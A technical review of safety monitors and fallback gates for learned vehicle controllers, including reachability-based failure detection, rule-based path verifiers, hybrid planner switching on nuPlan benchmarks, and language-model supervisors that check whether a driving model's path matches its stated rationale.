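Some position errors are harmless because the controller corrects them a moment later. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore train an alarm on what happens to the aircraft. They studied TaxiNet, a controller that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera and steers it along the runway. They calculated the set

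V = { x₀ : under TaxiNet, the aircraft leaves the runway within 10 seconds }

V is a backward reachable set with failure as the goal and TaxiNet as the only permitted controller. Chakraborty and colleagues approximated it with a neural network, using about a million simulated positions, three times of day and two cloud conditions. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for simulating every run separately. They could then automatically label each image as a failure if it was taken from a position inside V and as safe otherwise.

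Some of the failures were unexpected. From one position in the morning, TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway towards a marking at the side. At night, the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied successfully. The size of the position error did not reliably predict failure, since large errors were sometimes harmless and small ones sometimes led the aircraft off the runway. Disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet was also an unreliable predictor, since all five confidently gave wrong estimates in some positions.

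Chakraborty and colleagues trained a detector on 240,000 labelled images from three runways in the morning and at night. They tested it in the evening, on those runways and two new ones, with a conformal threshold meant to catch 99.5% of failure images. It caught 99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% with an ordinary threshold, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 89.8% compared with 94.3%. On the new runway at Newark, it caught only 98.1% in clear weather. On the one at San Francisco, it caught 99.9% but misclassified more than a quarter of all images, almost always as false alarms. The conformal guarantee did not apply to these tests because the images used to set the threshold came from other conditions. It also covers single images, whereas Sinha and colleagues' guarantee covers whole runs.

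The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each image that the detector flagged. It cut the share of states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. At 25 images a second, the aircraft slows by only 0.25 m/s each second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 metres. Harder braking might have prevented some of the remaining failures.

### From an empty runway to road traffic

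Both aircraft studies used a simulated runway without other traffic, where a stopped aircraft is safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so its recovery set must account for other vehicles. Reaching the hard shoulder also requires a position estimate from radar, lidar or another source that still works when the camera system fails.

The planner would also need a different description of perception errors. Sinha and colleagues allow the estimated position to be wrong by up to 1.3 metres sideways and the heading by up to 7 degrees. Such a margin cannot account for a missed car, because the planner has no estimate of that car's position to apply it to. Another sensor would have to detect the car, or the recovery plan would have to remain safe with a vehicle anywhere the camera might have missed one. To record such failures, developers would need a reliable way to find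 out afterwards which cars the detector had missed.

The recorded failures must also be independent and represent the roads where the car will drive. Twenty bad images from one foggy journey count as one failure. If a vision system fails once every 1,000 km, collecting 20 failures takes about 20,000 km of driving. A new season, city or software version can then change the distribution of failures, and developers would need new recordings or a defensible limit on how much the change matters.

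Calculating the failure set would also be harder for driving than for taxiing. Three numbers describe the taxiing aircraft: its distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline and its heading. Each nearby car adds about four more, for its position, speed and heading, so a merge among four cars adds 16. The calculation would also need a model of how those drivers respond, and simulated images realistic enough that the vision network fails in the same situations as it does on the road.

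## Checking and scoring planned paths: SafetyNet, SAH-Drive and Mosaic

Many driving policies output a planned path, a list of the car's intended positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A gate can check this path before the car follows it, instead of looking for warning signs in the camera image or inside the network. This check needs only the path, so it works for any planner, including one built on a language model.

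The simplest gate of this kind accepts or rejects the learned planner's path. Others score paths from a learned planner and a rule-based planner on the same scale and choose the better one.

### SafetyNet: rules behind a learned planner

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Woven Planet, a Toyota company, drove through downtown San Francisco. A network trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving takes in a map, the traffic lights and a list of detected road users, and proposes a path. A layer of rules then checks that the path is feasible, legal and free of collisions.

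A feasible path keeps its acceleration, curvature and their rates of change within limits that the engineers took from vehicle tests. A legal path doesn't run a stop sign or red light, violate another vehicle's right of way, or leave the drivable surface. The collision check rejects any path that overlaps the predicted positions of other road users or comes too close to them in distance or time.

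The car follows a path that passes every check without changing it. If the path fails, a conventional planner generates several others along the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. The same checks apply to these, and the car follows

the feasible candidate τᵢ with the smallest ‖τ_learned − τᵢ‖

If the learned planner cuts a corner, the replacement is therefore likely to be a version of the same turn that passes the checks, rather than a stop. But the rule doesn't favor wider safety margins, so it can select a candidate that only just passes over a safer one that differs more from the rejected path. The rule also doesn't cover the case where every candidate fails.

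Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving. The other road users kept to their recorded routes but could brake to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
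| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. Passive driving means falling behind the human driver in the recording while travelling at least 5 m/s slower. False alarms probably caused part of the increase in passive driving.

With the fallback layer on, collisions were close to zero even for networks trained on far less data, so the rules rather than the network seem to determine the collision rate. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how the conventional planner performs on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the learned planner adds.

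In more than 150 miles of road driving supervised by safety drivers, the fallback drove about 7.9% of the time, so the learned planner's execution rate was about 92%. This distance is too short to test the collision rate, because even a system with 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would complete 150 miles without one about half the time.

### What the benchmark scores measure

A pass-or-fail check can't choose between two paths that both pass. SAH-Drive and Mosaic therefore use scores modelled on nuPlan, a benchmark that starts simulated drives from recordings of real traffic. As *Driving is a Game* (2025) sets out, nuPlan multiplies several requirements by a weighted sum:

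score = (no at-fault collision) × (on the drivable area) × (right direction) × (enough progress) × (weighted sum of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort)

Each requirement normally counts as 1 or 0, so a single serious failure reduces the whole score to zero. Some lesser failures, such as hitting a traffic cone, count as 0.5. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered in the recording, and less than 20% is not enough. Time to collision and progress have equal weights, listed as 5 each in *Sequence of Expert* (2025). *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, describes the scoring as an initial, hand-tuned proposal.

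The published result is an average over many scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. Slow or jerky driving also loses points, so a score of 92 doesn't mean 8% of the drives failed. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, the human drivers' recorded paths score only 93.5, so a planner that scores 95 doesn't necessarily drive better than a person. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car by following the IDM.

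In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced interPlan because Val14 consists mostly of basic driving. They edited nuPlan recordings to create 80 harder scenarios, with ten each of construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, nudging around parked vehicles, overtaking through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The score also counts the required lane changes the car completes, and falls to zero if the car gets stuck behind an obstacle.

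The rule-based planner in both SAH-Drive and Mosaic is PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes and scores 92 on Val14 but only 42 on interPlan. It generates 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three positions (the centre of the lane and one metre to either side). It uses the IDM to set the speed along each path, simulates all 15 assuming other road users keep a constant velocity, and follows the one with the best score.

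### SAH-Drive: the learned planner as the specialist

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) pairs PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into possible paths in small steps. The system scores both planners' paths with a fast reimplementation of the nuPlan score and uses two thresholds to sort the results into poor, ordinary and excellent.

Under the score-based rule, if one planner's best path is poor and the other's is not, the planner with the better path drives. If both are poor, the learned planner drives. If neither is poor, the planner with the better recent record drives. Each planner's record is a weight w that changes with its score s, relative to the threshold s₁ for an excellent score:

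Δw = A₊ · exp(−1 / (τ₊·(s − s₁))) if s > s₁

Δw = −A₋ · exp(−1 / (τ₋·(s₁ − s))) if s < s₁

The constants A and τ set the size of the changes, and the weight changes more when the score is further from the threshold. Fan and colleagues call this a decision neuron, by analogy with how connections between brain cells strengthen and weaken.

Under the scenario-based rule, the system returns to PDM-Closed after it gets a set number of consecutive excellent scores, partly because it takes less computing time. If the learned planner gets a set number of consecutive low scores, the system treats the car as trapped, typically behind a vehicle it can't pass, and lets the learned planner keep searching for a way out.

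Here the roles are the reverse of those in SafetyNet, with the rule-based planner handling ordinary driving and the learned one taking over in difficult cases. In a 15-second drive straight through an ordinary nuPlan junction, the learned planner was active for 6.70% of the time. In a 30-second interPlan scenario, where the car had to overtake an illegally parked vehicle, it was active for 43.33%. These are single runs, so they don't establish typical rates.

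The rule for two poor scores hands the worst situations to the unverified planner, which is the opposite of what a Simplex architecture does. Handing over control is reasonable when PDM-Closed is stuck behind a parked van and scores zero for lack of progress. But a predicted collision also scores zero, so the rule doesn't distinguish a stuck car from one about to crash. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) describes a hybrid with the same ambiguity, in which a learned policy takes control when all 15 of PDM-Closed's paths score zero. A safer rule would treat the two cases separately, since a stuck car can wait.

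When SAH-Drive selects the learned planner, it follows a weighted average of the best path from each planner. This moderates the diffusion model's more aggressive paths, but an average of two safe paths can be unsafe. For example, averaging a path that passes a parked van with one that stops behind it may produce a path that hits the van's corner, so the averaged path needs its own check.

In Fan and colleagues' tests on interPlan, SAH-Drive scored 64, its learned planner alone scored 62 and its rule-based planner alone scored 40. Switching thus added two points to the learned planner's score. Changing the size of the network had a larger effect, moving the score from 53 to 64. SAH-Drive relies on PDM-Closed in ordinary driving, but it scored slightly lower than PDM-Closed alone on Val14 with reacting traffic (90 against 92). The junction drive took 16.15 seconds to compute on a desktop computer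 with a powerful graphics card, slightly longer than the drive itself.

### Mosaic: check first, then score

Mosaic is based on arbitration graphs, which researchers first used in robot football to choose among behaviours. Each component of the graph can propose a command, such as a path for changing lanes. An arbitrator ranks the proposals that currently apply. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) added a verifier that checks the proposals in order of rank, and the car follows the first one that passes. If none passes, the graph moves on to fallbacks such as continuing the last manoeuvre. The final fallback, an emergency stop, needs no verification.

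In one of their simulations, a car without the verifier starts to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and collides at 5.3 seconds with a faster vehicle approaching in the target lane. With the verifier, the car stays in its lane until the other vehicle has passed. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that safety then depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions. Their assumptions were strict, since every proposal had to include a fail-safe trajectory that avoids everywhere other vehicles could be.

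*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler verifier, which assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity and rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. At each step, it checks one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive, a learned planner. Mosaic uses the hybrid variant from *FlowDrive* (2025), which isn't purely learned because it adds a selection step after the network.

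Mosaic then scores the remaining paths:

S = S_coll · S_driv · S_dir · G_prog · (7·S_ttc + 5·S_prog + 2·S_comf) / 14

The first three terms score a path for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. G_prog reduces the score of a path along which the car hardly moves, and the bracket combines time to collision, progress and comfort. All terms lie between 0 and 1. The car follows the path with the higher score, or FlowDrive's path if the scores are tied. If neither path passes the verifier, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

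The collision term gives too little weight to hitting a pedestrian, a flaw that the verifier mostly hides. The term is 1 minus the largest predicted overlap with another road user, divided by the car's own area. A pedestrian who takes up 0.4 m² can therefore lower the score of a 10 m² car by at most 4%. Time to collision lowers it somewhat more, but a path that leads into a pedestrian can still win until the predicted impact is two seconds away.

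### What the verifier and the choice each contribute

The collisions and zero scores in this table come from the 1,118 Val14 scenarios with reacting traffic.

| System | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan | At-fault collisions | Scores of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive alone | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 | 25 | 32 |
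| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier | – | 92.37 | – | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's verifier | – | 93.37 | – | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no verifier | – | 92.82 | – | 40 | 38 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 | 16 | 17 |

Mosaic's verifier and its emergency stop account for the reduction in collisions. Each planner has its own emergency check, but it works only below 5 m/s and brakes half as hard as Mosaic's. When the verifier replaces those checks, a car using one planner collides about as rarely as a car choosing between two. Choosing between planners raises the average score and reduces the number of zero scores, which a car can also get by leaving the road or getting stuck.

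A second planner helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Over 166,806 steps, PDM-Closed's path failed verification in 0.45% and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. Both failed in 197 steps (0.12%), and each time the car made an emergency stop. If the failures were independent, both would have failed in only about 3 steps. When FlowDrive's path failed, PDM-Closed's still passed about two-thirds of the time.

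Mosaic's gain on interPlan is large, about 10 points over FlowDrive alone, but it depends on few scenarios. Nearly 4 of those points come from the ten accident sites, where each planner scored zero on its own and Mosaic averaged 29.8. As few as three successful drives could produce that average. Another 5 to 6 points come from lane changes in medium and dense traffic, where Mosaic scored 62 and 63, almost the same as PDM-Closed. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed earns such scores by driving safely and comfortably without ever reaching the required lane. Much of the lane-change gain may therefore come from staying in the wrong lane instead of attempting a bad lane change.

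### How the weight on progress changes the choice

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and another car is approaching in the next lane. PDM-Closed proposes staying behind the lorry, and FlowDrive proposes changing lanes. Both paths pass the verifier, and every term outside the bracket is 1. With the lane change, the two cars would collide in 2.1 seconds if both held their speed and heading. Mosaic divides this time by 3 seconds, so the lane change scores 0.7 for time to collision.

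| Path | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score, progress weight 5 | Score, progress weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12/14 = **0.857** | 15/19 = 0.789 |
| Change lanes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 11.4/14 = 0.814 | 15.9/19 = **0.837** |

With Mosaic's weight of 5 on progress, the car stays behind the lorry. If developers double that weight, the car changes lanes in the same traffic. The choice changes at a weight of 7, where the lane change's 0.3 advantage in progress offsets its 0.3 disadvantage in time to collision.

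Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights for progress and time to collision, and the Val14 score varied by only 0.33 points, so close choices like this one have little effect on the average. They could still matter for safety, because a few more risky lane changes would barely change an average over 1,118 scenarios.

### When other road users depart from the forecast

Both the verifier and the score depend on a forecast of where other road users will be. If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², after two seconds it is 8 metres behind where a constant-velocity forecast puts it. Replanning ten times a second corrects the error as the car ahead slows, but by then the gap is smaller. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of Mosaic's 16 collisions to this kind of forecast and to errors in the recorded positions. They consider the other 12 collisions to be artefacts of the benchmark, including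 five in drives that began in or just before an unavoidable collision.

A more accurate forecast may not help a planner that uses it poorly. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several learned planners the true future movements of other road users, and the planners drove no better. One planner hit a pedestrian when given perfect predictions but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones. A verifier that uses the forecast only to detect collisions should benefit more directly from greater accuracy.

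The benchmark's traffic also favours the rule-based planner, because the reacting cars follow the same model that PDM-Closed uses to set its speed. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced those cars with ones whose behaviour a network had learned from recordings. On Test14-Hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33 and the learned Diffusion-Planner's rose from 68.83 to 75.70, which reversed their order. Peng and colleagues did not test SAH-Drive or Mosaic. The hybrid in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* varied even more, scoring 74 with one kind of simulated driver and 39 with unusually cautious ones, where it did no better than its learned policy alone.

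In Mosaic, both planners and the verifier use the same ready-made list of road users, so none of them can respond to a car that is missing from it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested rule-based planners in a photorealistic simulator, using the camera-based detections of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best rule-based planner completed the route in 31 of those (17%) using the same detections. Look changed the planner for the whole drive rather than switching during it, but the result suggests that a second planner with the same perception would prevent only a minority of such crashes.

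### A safe path from an unsafe policy

A check on one path covers only the next few seconds of a policy's behaviour. The car follows the path briefly and then plans again, so it drives only the first part of each path. The resulting drive may be unsafe even if each path would be safe when followed to the end. For example, a car could begin to overtake on one planner's path, switch to the other planner's path for staying in lane, and no longer have time to do either safely.

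SafetyNet showed a related failure in simulation. The learned planner's last accepted path took the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The next path failed the checks, but from that position the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from the other vehicle. The earlier path had passed the checks because the rules did not limit how close the car could drive to the line.

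A check that looks only a short time ahead can also accept a manoeuvre that later ends in a collision. In Spieker and colleagues' lane change, the collision came 3.4 seconds after the manoeuvre began. A verifier that looks two seconds ahead could not have rejected the manoeuvre at the start, and braking might no longer have helped once the car was across the line.

Two seconds can also be too short on a wet road. If the tyres can manage only 4 m/s², a car at 90 km/h needs 78 metres to stop, but an obstacle two seconds ahead is 50 metres away. The straight-line stop is unsuitable for bends. On a dry curve with a radius of 300 metres, the same car braking at 8 m/s² would end up about 2.5 metres off its original line, far enough to leave its lane. To rule out such cases, a verifier would have to accept only paths that keep the car in states from which it can recover.

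### Scoring paths with the benchmark's own measure

SAH-Drive chooses paths with a reimplementation of the nuPlan score, and Mosaic uses a formula that closely resembles it. Both must rely on forecasts of the future, so a high benchmark score still requires good forecasts and good paths. But if the benchmark gives too much weight to progress, the planner does too, and its benchmark score won't reveal the mistake. interPlan provides only a partial check, because it extends the same score.

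Look's results give some idea of the size of this advantage. Its rule-based planners use their own cost functions, and the best of them scored 90.0 on Val14 with recorded traffic, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed. On Test14-Hard with reacting traffic, it scored 79.3 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the scorer, because the planners also generate different paths. Test14-Hard also consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed performed poorly on them.

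Near the top of the scale, a gain of one or two points on Val14 may reflect how a planner handles faults in the simulation. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation faults, such as a car starting off the road, and in another eight the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Counting collisions, excluding unavoidable ones, would be a more independent test. In Le Large and colleagues' raw collision count, choosing between two planners made no difference.

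## Supervising driving models that reason in language

Some learned planners are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take in camera images and text, such as a navigation instruction, and output a path, often with a short rationale such as "slow down because the light ahead is red". A gate can check the path as before, and also whether the path matches the rationale.

The rationale and the path can disagree because nothing in the design of such models forces them to match. In Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model that NVIDIA released in August 2026, a network with 32 billion parameters interprets video from up to seven cameras and writes the rationale. A second network, with 2 billion parameters, turns the first network's internal signals into a path.

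A language model can also help decide what the car does after a check has failed.

### AutoAgent0: check, recover, then brake

*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of this second kind, which wraps around an existing driving policy without retraining it. The supervisor reasons in language, although the policies it was tested with do not.

The supervisor first builds its own list of road users with a separate detector, so it doesn't inherit everything the policy has missed. It can compare the detections with lidar and ask a language model to look at any object on which they disagree. A rule-based verifier then scores each path that the policy proposes:

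score = C · D · P · (5·T + 5·E + 2·K) / 12, and the path passes if score ≥ 0.43

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| C, collision | 0 if the path leads to a collision within 1.5 s (3 s for pedestrians), otherwise 1 |
| D, road area | 1 in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder, 0 off the road |
| P, pedestrians | 0 if the time-to-collision test fails because of a pedestrian, otherwise 1 |
| T, time to collision | 1 or 0 |
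| E, progress | Between 0 and 1 |
| K, lane keeping | 1 or 0 |

The collision check covers a longer period when the car needs more time to stop, whereas Mosaic's always covered two seconds. The factor P also prevents a path towards a pedestrian from winning, which Mosaic's scoring allowed. P does not protect other vehicles in this way, so a path that fails the time-to-collision test because of a car can still score 7/12 (0.58) and pass. A path that scores zero on any two of the last three terms gets at most 5/12 (0.42), which is why the threshold is 0.43. In the main configuration, the road and lane checks apply only to the end of the path, so a path that crosses a pavement halfway along could pass.

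If no path passes, the language model receives the front-camera images and the reasons for the rejection, and picks from 15 recovery moves. These include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, swerving, borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle, and a three-point turn. Conventional code turns the chosen move into several paths with different speeds and distances, and the verifier checks them all. If they all fail, the language model receives the new reasons and can pick again, up to three calls in total. After that, the car brakes without any verification.

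### What AutoAgent0 gained

The main tests used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Each pair has an ordinary route and a version of it with an unusual hazard, such as animals crossing or a wall with a picture of a road on it. A route counts as a success if the car completes it without a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout.

| Driving policy | Success alone | Success with AutoAgent0 |
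|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% |

Part of the gain for the first two policies comes from better perception. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, while the supervisor adds lidar and radar. The supervisor's detector comes from BridgeDrive, with two extra modules that Liu and colleagues trained on CARLA data to find pedestrians and fixed obstacles. A car with this equipment could drive with BridgeDrive alone and succeed about as often as it would with the supervised SparseDriveV2. The supervised SparseDriveV2 succeeded more often than BridgeDrive on the altered routes (81.0% against 75.0%) but less often on the ordinary ones (85.7% against 95.0%).

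BridgeDrive improved less, but its improvement is better evidence of the supervision's effect because the policy already had lidar. Its success rate hardly changed on ordinary routes but rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on the altered ones.

The supervisor also helped on NavSafe-∞, a set of 280 dangerous scenarios with photorealistic images. With the two extra detection modules switched off, it raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

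Liu and colleagues then added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive.

| Parts in use | Success | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| Verifier, with braking if it rejects every path | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| The same, with the corrected list of road users | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| The same, with recovery moves | 83.4% | 14.5 |
| All parts, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 11.0 |

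The verifier prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that can only brake often fails to finish. The recovery moves got more cars to their destination but almost tripled the collisions, since a car that drives around a blockage can hit something that a stationary car would not. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how bad it is for a car to get stuck. The success rate counts stranded and crashed cars equally as failures, so it favours the recovery planner.

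The choice of move also matters. When the system picked moves at random, the success rate was 73.0%, slightly lower than with braking alone, with 21 collisions per 100 routes. Letting the language model pick the move raised the success rate to 77.0%. Most of the remaining improvement came from telling the model why the verifier had rejected its earlier choices. With three attempts, the success rate was 77.3% without that information and 83.4% with it.

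On one blocked road, the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept changing its move while misjudging the blocking vehicle's direction of travel, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. Anthropic's Opus 5, the model in the main tests, tried to pass on the right, failed, reversed to make room and then got through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also misread the other vehicle at first, but it had chosen to wait, so the mistake did no harm.

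Thirty-four of the routes were used to test the threshold, and the results show that a gate can reject too much or too little. At 0.84, where any failed term leads to rejection, there were no collisions but 12 timeouts. At 0.01, there were six collisions and four timeouts. The chosen value of 0.43 gave two of each, but 0.45 gave five collisions. There is no obvious reason for a stricter threshold to cause more collisions, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

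Simpler supervisors did worse. Liu and colleagues tested six on 160 routes, including minimum-distance rules that trigger braking, and all six lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate. They built or adapted the six themselves, and a specialist in any one method might have got better results with it.

The biggest obstacle to using AutoAgent0 on a road is its response time. A request to Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds, and the simulator paused the traffic while it waited. A car at 50 km/h covers 65 metres in that time. The delay matters little to a car already stopped behind a broken-down lorry, but a moving car would need something else to keep it safe until the answer arrived. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for low-level safety control that runs independently.

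### Taking over the speed but not the steering

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) can hand part of the driving to the fallback, whereas a Simplex architecture hands over the whole car. At a merge, for example, the learned model may keep steering along its own path while a conventional routine decides when to go and how fast. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the system with several driving models, two of which, AutoMoT and SimLingo, are VLAs.

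A small language model with 2 billion parameters processes the scene every quarter of a second of simulated time and proposes tasks, such as passing an obstacle or yielding, which conventional routines carry out. Unlike in AutoAgent0, the car doesn't wait for the language model, which runs in the background. A task continues even after the language model stops proposing it. In one run, the car finished returning to its lane after the proposal to pass the obstacle had disappeared.

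ROSE-Drive also returns control to the learned model differently. Jäger and colleagues used a minimum waiting time, whereas ROSE-Drive can let the model drive on a trial basis. During the trial, the task stays responsible and takes over again if the car fails to make progress without good reason.

Huang and colleagues compared these choices on 62 routes from Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, with one run for each configuration.

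| Configuration | Successful routes (of 62) |
|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| Rule-based planner in place of AutoMoT, same routines | 27 |
| Routines take over the whole car | 41 |
| Immediate return of control, without a trial | 55 |
| Full ROSE-Drive | 60 |

Taking over the whole car barely helped, while sharing control succeeded on almost every route. The test setup limits how far this result generalizes. During a full takeover, a rule-based planner supplied whatever the routine did not, and that planner was worse than AutoMoT, which is the weak-fallback case from the failure-rate formula. A better conventional planner might have narrowed the difference. Also, 18 of the 62 routes were chosen because AutoMoT did badly on them, and the system's developers had used this benchmark to improve it.

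On Fail2Drive, ROSE-Drive raised BridgeDrive's success rate to 96.5%, compared with 90.3% for AutoAgent0. The comparison is unfair to AutoAgent0 because Huang and colleagues revised ROSE-Drive's routines after studying runs on Fail2Drive. Before that revision, ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64.0% to 82.0% and SimLingo's from 67.2% to 80.0%. Longest6 is a cleaner test because they kept its 36 routes out of development. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. AutoMoT's score rose from 25 to 52, which is a large gain but still means the car drives badly.

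### A direction monitor that never fired

A VLA that receives its instructions as text can misunderstand them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, tested a Simplex monitor for one such mistake, in which the instruction is to turn and the planned path goes straight on. The driving model was LMDrive, which outputs a list of points for the car to follow. The monitor calculates the direction of the last point:

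θ = arctan(x / y)

Here x is the distance to the right of the car and y is the distance ahead. θ must be below −20° before a left turn and above 20° before a right turn. A path that ends 8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left has θ = −14°, so the monitor would reject it. If the path ends 3 metres to the left instead, θ is −20.6° and the path passes. The check stops when the car enters the junction, because a car halfway through a turn already points in the new direction, so its path looks straight. A second check detects when the car applies the throttle for about 1.5 seconds without moving.

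If either check fails, CARLA's rule-based driver takes over for at least a second. It gets the map and the exact position of every road user from the simulator, so it is a much better fallback than any real car could have.

The conventional controller never took over, because neither check failed in the 96 runs that Li and colleagues logged with the monitor on. The monitor nevertheless seems to have made the driving worse. Their paper is mainly about rewriting the text that LMDrive receives so that it links the instruction to the relevant hazards ("turn left, but yield to the pedestrian"). With this text, a version of LMDrive that they had trained further scored 40.45 without the monitor and 35.74 with it. The two 95% intervals overlap slightly, but the fall of 4.7 points is a little more than the combined margin of error of about 4.0.

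Li and colleagues blame the monitor's software, which limited steering to 80% of the maximum and throttle to 90% even when no check had failed. They say the richer text helped the model see hazards earlier and steer harder to avoid them, but the limits restricted those manoeuvres. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the tests without the limits. With LMDrive's ordinary text, the monitor made no clear difference.

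A monitor that never triggers doesn't show that a car is driving well. The cars in these two configurations completed less than half of their routes on average, so they had many problems that neither check was designed to detect. Li and colleagues had the opposite problem with an emergency brake that acted whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. It triggered so often that cars stopped and restarted until they ran out of time, and the score fell from 32 to 22.

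### Checking the path against the stated reason

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) check the VLA's path against its own rationale. They collected 150 rationale-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, a smaller predecessor of Alpamayo 2 Super, in scenes a simulator had reconstructed from real drives. People then judged each pair.

They first judged each rationale without looking at the path, and counted it as reliable if it matched what the cameras showed, proposed something safe, and made sense. Of the 150 rationales, 100 were reliable. Most of the others described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Rationales for keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. The text is therefore least trustworthy in situations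 such as merges, where it would be most useful to a gate.

Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 did not match the path that came with them. To find such mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues had a language model score how well each rationale agreed with its path.

At first, bends made it hard to compare the rationale with the path. In one scene, the rationale said to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the rationale said. Adding these lane measurements made every language model tested more accurate. With Opus 5.5, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane measurements, it caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. A version that matched fixed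 phrases to fixed movements caught only 9 mismatches.

Speed is also a problem. Alpamayo produces a new path every tenth of a second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds to check one, and a small model running locally took 30 seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the four. Consecutive paths overlap, so the car may not need to check every one.

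Waiting for two flags in a row is another way to use that overlap. With the small local model, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

### Why agreement doesn't show that the plan is right

The people who judged the pairs also marked whether each path was safe. For the 100 reliable rationales, the results were as follows.

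| | Safe path | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the rationale | 72 | 2 |
| Path does not match | 19 | 7 |

A mismatch between the path and what the model said is a warning sign, since 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with only 3% of the matching ones. But 19 of the 26 mismatches were harmless, so a gate that switched on every mismatch would usually switch unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe paths from especially hazardous scenes, again with reliable rationales, and five of these paths matched what the model had said. Over both sets, a perfect consistency monitor would have missed 7 of 24 unsafe paths.

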